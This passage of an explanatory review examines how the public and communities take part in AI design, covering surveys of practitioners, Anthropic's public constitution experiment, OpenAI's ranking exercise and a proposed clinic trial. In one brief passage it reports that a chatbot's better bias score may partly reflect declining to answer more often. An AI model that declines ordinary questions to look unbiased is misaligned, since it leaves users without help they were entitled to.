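| The user interface, such as how the system explains its output | 80 |
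| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, such as which information it uses or when it flags a case | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 met the participants only once. Just three involved community members from beginning to end.

The zero in the table is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would have missed projects that ended when a community rejected AI at the first meeting. The review is good evidence that people who join an AI project seldom get to question its purpose, but it doesn't measure how often communities stop such projects before they start.

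The review also covers what participants were allowed to influence, which may differ from what they changed. All 80 projects invited comments on the interface, but some teams may have ignored them. Other participants may have had informal influence that does not appear in the published paper.

### Five cases from Scandinavian researchers

Researchers can use case studies to trace a comment through to the finished design. Elmqvist and colleagues describe five projects, and in some, participants clearly changed what the researchers or developers built.

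Quality inspectors at LEGO measure bricks to catch production faults. In workshops, they told researchers that many errors involved bricks that look nearly the same from either side. The researchers then trained an image recognition system to tell which way round a brick was lying and show where to measure it. They demonstrated several displays, including augmented reality glasses. The inspectors rejected the glasses and preferred an ordinary screen, so the team built one into the measuring table's surface. The researchers alone chose the AI methods.

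A start-up that sells local weather forecasts had a similar experience with farmers. Its maps showed the probability of rain, but farmers were used to radar maps with sharp edges. The company worried that a user would think "this looks different, it's probably worse", so it redesigned the maps as a compromise between the two styles. A farmer also sat on its advisory board, but the company made the technical decisions about the model, and it owns the weather stations and their data.

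These documented changes are better evidence than a general statement that users were helpful. It is less clear that both were improvements. The inspectors knew better than anyone which display suited their work. The familiar maps that the farmers preferred may have made the forecasts easier to read, but a sharper map can also make an uncertain forecast look certain. The company could have tested this by giving farmers each kind of map and comparing their decisions about when to harvest.

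A project with Danish-literature teachers and their pupils went further by having the pupils train a language model. The pupils labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, discussed their disagreements and used the labels as training data. The project pooled labels from several classrooms to train stronger models, which it gave back to those classes. Labelling examples is easier to learn than designing a model, so it may be a practical way for other communities to influence how a model behaves. However, the project team still designed the task and tools that the pupils used.

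The other two cases concern creative professionals and volunteer Wikipedia editors. Designers who tried an AI tool welcomed its ideas early in a session but preferred to choose and refine without it. The Wikipedia tool highlights sentences where an editor might add a link, and people do the editing. Its developers tested it with five editors who had all worked on AI for Wikipedia before, so their approval is weak evidence of how other editors would react.

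Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that early participation saves money by preventing expensive mistakes. This is plausible, since LEGO's inspectors, for instance, rejected the glasses before anyone had bought them for a factory. But nobody calculated the savings, and none of the cases includes a similar project without participation. Elmqvist and colleagues support participatory design, chose cases that at least one of them already knew, and say that the cases illustrate their framework and do not test it. Most of the participants had a recognised profession or an established role, which gave them more standing with developers than many marginalised groups have.

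### Participation inside companies

Most people use assistants made by companies, which seldom publish accounts of how they handle feedback. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) tried to find out by interviewing nine people who worked in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT first appeared.

The interviewees liked the idea of public participation but had little experience of it. Many could name methods, such as citizens' juries, but did not describe a project in which their company had used one. They said participation was expensive, nobody had clear responsibility for it, and companies gained nothing by publishing the results. Some feared exploiting people from marginalised groups. One recalled the attitude that a company could talk "to some Black people", hear that the product was fine and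 declare itself responsible. This interviewee also remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in these companies gave the public no power to decide and had little lasting effect. They chose many of their interviewees for an interest in participation, so other staff probably knew even less about it. Some companies have since run much larger public exercises. A later survey gives a better idea of ordinary practice.

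### A survey of 130 AI practitioners

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the goals official guidance sets for participation with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

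The guidance gives five main reasons to involve people. Twenty-six of the organisations want to share decision-making power more widely, and the same number want developers to understand the setting where people will use a system. Twenty-two want better warning of risks, 16 want more public understanding and trust, and 15 want the public to be able to monitor AI.

The practitioners based most of their answers on one system they had worked on, which made it harder to describe an ideal process instead of a real one. Their main reasons for seeking input were close to those of market research: to understand people's needs (58%), hear their concerns (52%) and make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system would affect.

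They also mostly involved people who would use or approve the product. Typical users took part in 58% of cases and outside specialists in 23%. The gap was much wider for other people:

| Group | Practitioners who expected the system to affect it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Users at particular risk took part in fewer than a tenth of cases. A company might therefore test a hiring assistant with recruiters and never speak to a rejected applicant.

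Kallina and colleagues found that 34 of the 37 practitioners who expected to affect the public had not involved it. This finding is more secure than their claim that developers were no more likely to involve a group if their system affected it, which their figures do not quite support. Three of those 37 practitioners (8%) had involved the public, compared with two of the other 93 (2%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cases the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

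Participation usually came late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and developers had normally settled the product's purpose by then. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its future users or other affected people. Managers or client companies set the objectives, and only three interviewees said they had used outside opinions to check whether those objectives made sense.

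Even when developers collected opinions, some struggled to act on them. Eight interviewees said the results could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said the same of what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like what Groves and colleagues had heard. The same person had reported a serious risk to a vulnerable group, but managers were interested only in the possible bad publicity.

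Kallina and colleagues suggest using the law to change these incentives. For example, it could require companies to complete an assessment at the start of a project, reporting how they had agreed the system's purpose with affected communities. The researchers' survey gives this idea mixed support. In regulated industries, 59% of practitioners involved their company's legal team, compared with 29% in unregulated industries, and 17% involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 2%. But only 3% involved the general public, compared with 5% in unregulated industries. Regulation seems to bring in lawyers and assessors unless it specifically requires someone else. Even a specific requirement might produce mainly paperwork, as it can when American public agencies have to document their consultations.

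The sample was far from typical of the industry worldwide. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through the paid panel Prolific and the rest through social media. Most respondents were men (82%) and lived in Europe (84%), and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. Only 30% described a product for the general public. Most of the others worked on systems for use inside organisations, where there may be less reason to consult the public.

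The recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who care about it. If so, the true figures could be even lower. The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots and voice assistants.

### Anthropic's public constitution

One company experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did compare a chatbot trained with public input to one trained without it. The two chatbots differed only in their constitution, a written list of principles for the model to follow. Members of the public supplied one list, and the other was already in use for the Claude models made by Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers worked.

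The public list came from Anthropic's vote among 1,002 American adults. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement and, after 30 votes, add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, one of which was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

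*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The researchers did try to limit the majority's power. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received this score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.77 and pass. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, it would score only 0.57 and fail, even though those who agreed would make up more than three-quarters of people if the groups were equal in size.

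The formula protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but it protects a small one much less. Suppose one voting group has 400 members, ten of whom are deaf. If all ten reject a statement about voice assistants that 90% of the others accept, the group's agreement falls only to 88%. The deaf participants may know far more about the subject, but their votes hardly affect the score.

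Some marginalised people may also have been missing from the sample. The researchers matched it to the American population by age, sex, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them do the same for race. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, who had given poor-quality answers in a pilot. They expected this to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the roughly four in ten who had not were probably older and poorer than average. Huang and colleagues recommend that other teams teach more about AI and allow more time for discussion when they use the method with communities that have little experience of the technology.

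The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

The finished chatbots did almost equally well in tests of language (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. Its lead of 22 points on the rating scale means raters would choose it about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score inconsistently, so there is reason for some caution about the result.

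Both chatbots had the same training data and settings, so a newer model or a larger budget cannot explain the difference in bias. Some of the improvement may still come from greater caution. The bias test's questions lack enough information for a definite answer, so a chatbot that often declines to take sides will do well on it. In a separate test of political opinions, the public version declined more often.

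The experiment also cannot show that the public's involvement was necessary, since Anthropic's staff could have written a rule about disability themselves. It does show that the public made accessibility a specific focus when the staff had not, which is a modest argument for consulting the public.

Connecting a particular rule to a particular answer is harder. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public version explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. That fits the public's preference for objectivity, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either chatbot followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle.

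In January 2026 Anthropic published a new kind of constitution for Claude, which states the behaviour Anthropic wants and explains the reasons for it, according to Fortune (2026). People can vote on short rules far more easily than on a long argument, so a public exercise for this kind of document might have to ask people to discuss difficult cases and give their reasons.

### OpenAI's public rankings

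OpenAI used difficult cases in its 2025 ranking exercise. Each participant saw five to 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and could explain their choices in their own language. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

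The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that its model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules, so a different model could have produced a different figure. A community also had little chance to raise its main concern if OpenAI's chosen requests didn't cover it.

An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If 5% of the participants belonged to a group whose rankings agreed with the model's only 40% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80% as long as agreement among everyone else was about 82%. OpenAI says its participants varied in age, gender, race and education, but a varied sample protects a small group only if someone examines that group's answers separately. The company has published the data, so outside researchers can look for such differences where the groups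 are large enough.

OpenAI compared two methods of turning the rankings into proposals, one automated and one led by a researcher. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. However, reading everything by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows. A company that consults a million people will probably use software to summarise what they say, and unusual concerns will be the easiest to miss.

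Even the changes that OpenAI adopted may not have altered the assistant straight away. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules often describe behaviour the company hopes to achieve within the next three months, and that its models do not yet follow them completely. To trace a participant's influence on the assistant, a researcher would have to find the participant's comment, the new rule, and a difference between the model's answers before and after the rule.

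The same 2026 account says that OpenAI has made many changes in response to public feedback, including feedback from online forms, published criticism and organised exercises. It does not link those changes to particular comments, and OpenAI staff still approve the final wording. In February 2025, OpenAI described its pilot studies as preparation for much broader public input.

Arrangements like these fit the private organisation-led tier in *The Right to AI*, which proposes a public right to help govern AI. In this tier, companies take some account of users' opinions but keep control of the data and the model's behaviour. The company can also stop asking for opinions at any time.

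### Testing tailored assistants against ordinary ones

Smaller experiments have compared assistants tailored to a community with more ordinary ones, with mixed results. The breast cancer chatbot's characters had no clear advantage over plain facts, and speakers of African American English slightly preferred advice in standard English. But training on local recordings clearly improved speech recognition.

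Community participation can be useful even when tailoring an assistant to the community is not. If residents hear two versions of an assistant and choose the one that uses standard English, they have saved the team from building something residents would have disliked. An assistant can also use a community's dialect, names and pictures without anyone from the community having decided anything about it. Experiments that vary only the finished product cannot separate the effects of participation from those of tailoring.

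The speech result has a similar limitation. It shows that the recordings were useful, but people can contribute recordings without having any say in the project.

A team could test the effect of participation more directly by making a plan before it meets residents. At the imagined clinic, the developers would write down the instructions, reference content and voice they would choose on their own, then set the plan aside and design a second version with residents. Both versions could run on the same language model, so the extra cost would be modest. The developers would have to spend equal time testing and correcting each version, or the residents' version might perform better only because it had received more work.

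The clinic would then send each caller to one version at random. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of callers who get the help they need from each version, the number of callers needed for each is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the ordinary version helps 50% of callers and the residents' version helps 60%, the clinic needs about 385 callers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the residents' version helps only 55%, it needs about 1,560 for each. Many design studies involve a few dozen people, so they would probably miss even the larger difference, and a study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one.

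Even ten thousand calls would compare only two assistants, and the one group of residents involved may have had an unusually good idea. To learn whether participation generally helps, researchers would need many clinics, half of them randomly chosen to design their assistants with residents. A charity or health service that funds several similar projects could arrange this more easily than a single clinic.

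The choice of measure can also determine which version does better. Suppose the residents' version more often offers to put callers through to a nurse. It would do badly if the clinic measured success by how many calls ended without staff involvement, but it might do well if the clinic asked callers a week later whether they had got the right treatment. Residents and clinic staff should agree on the measure before the first call, because afterwards each side will know which one favours its own version.
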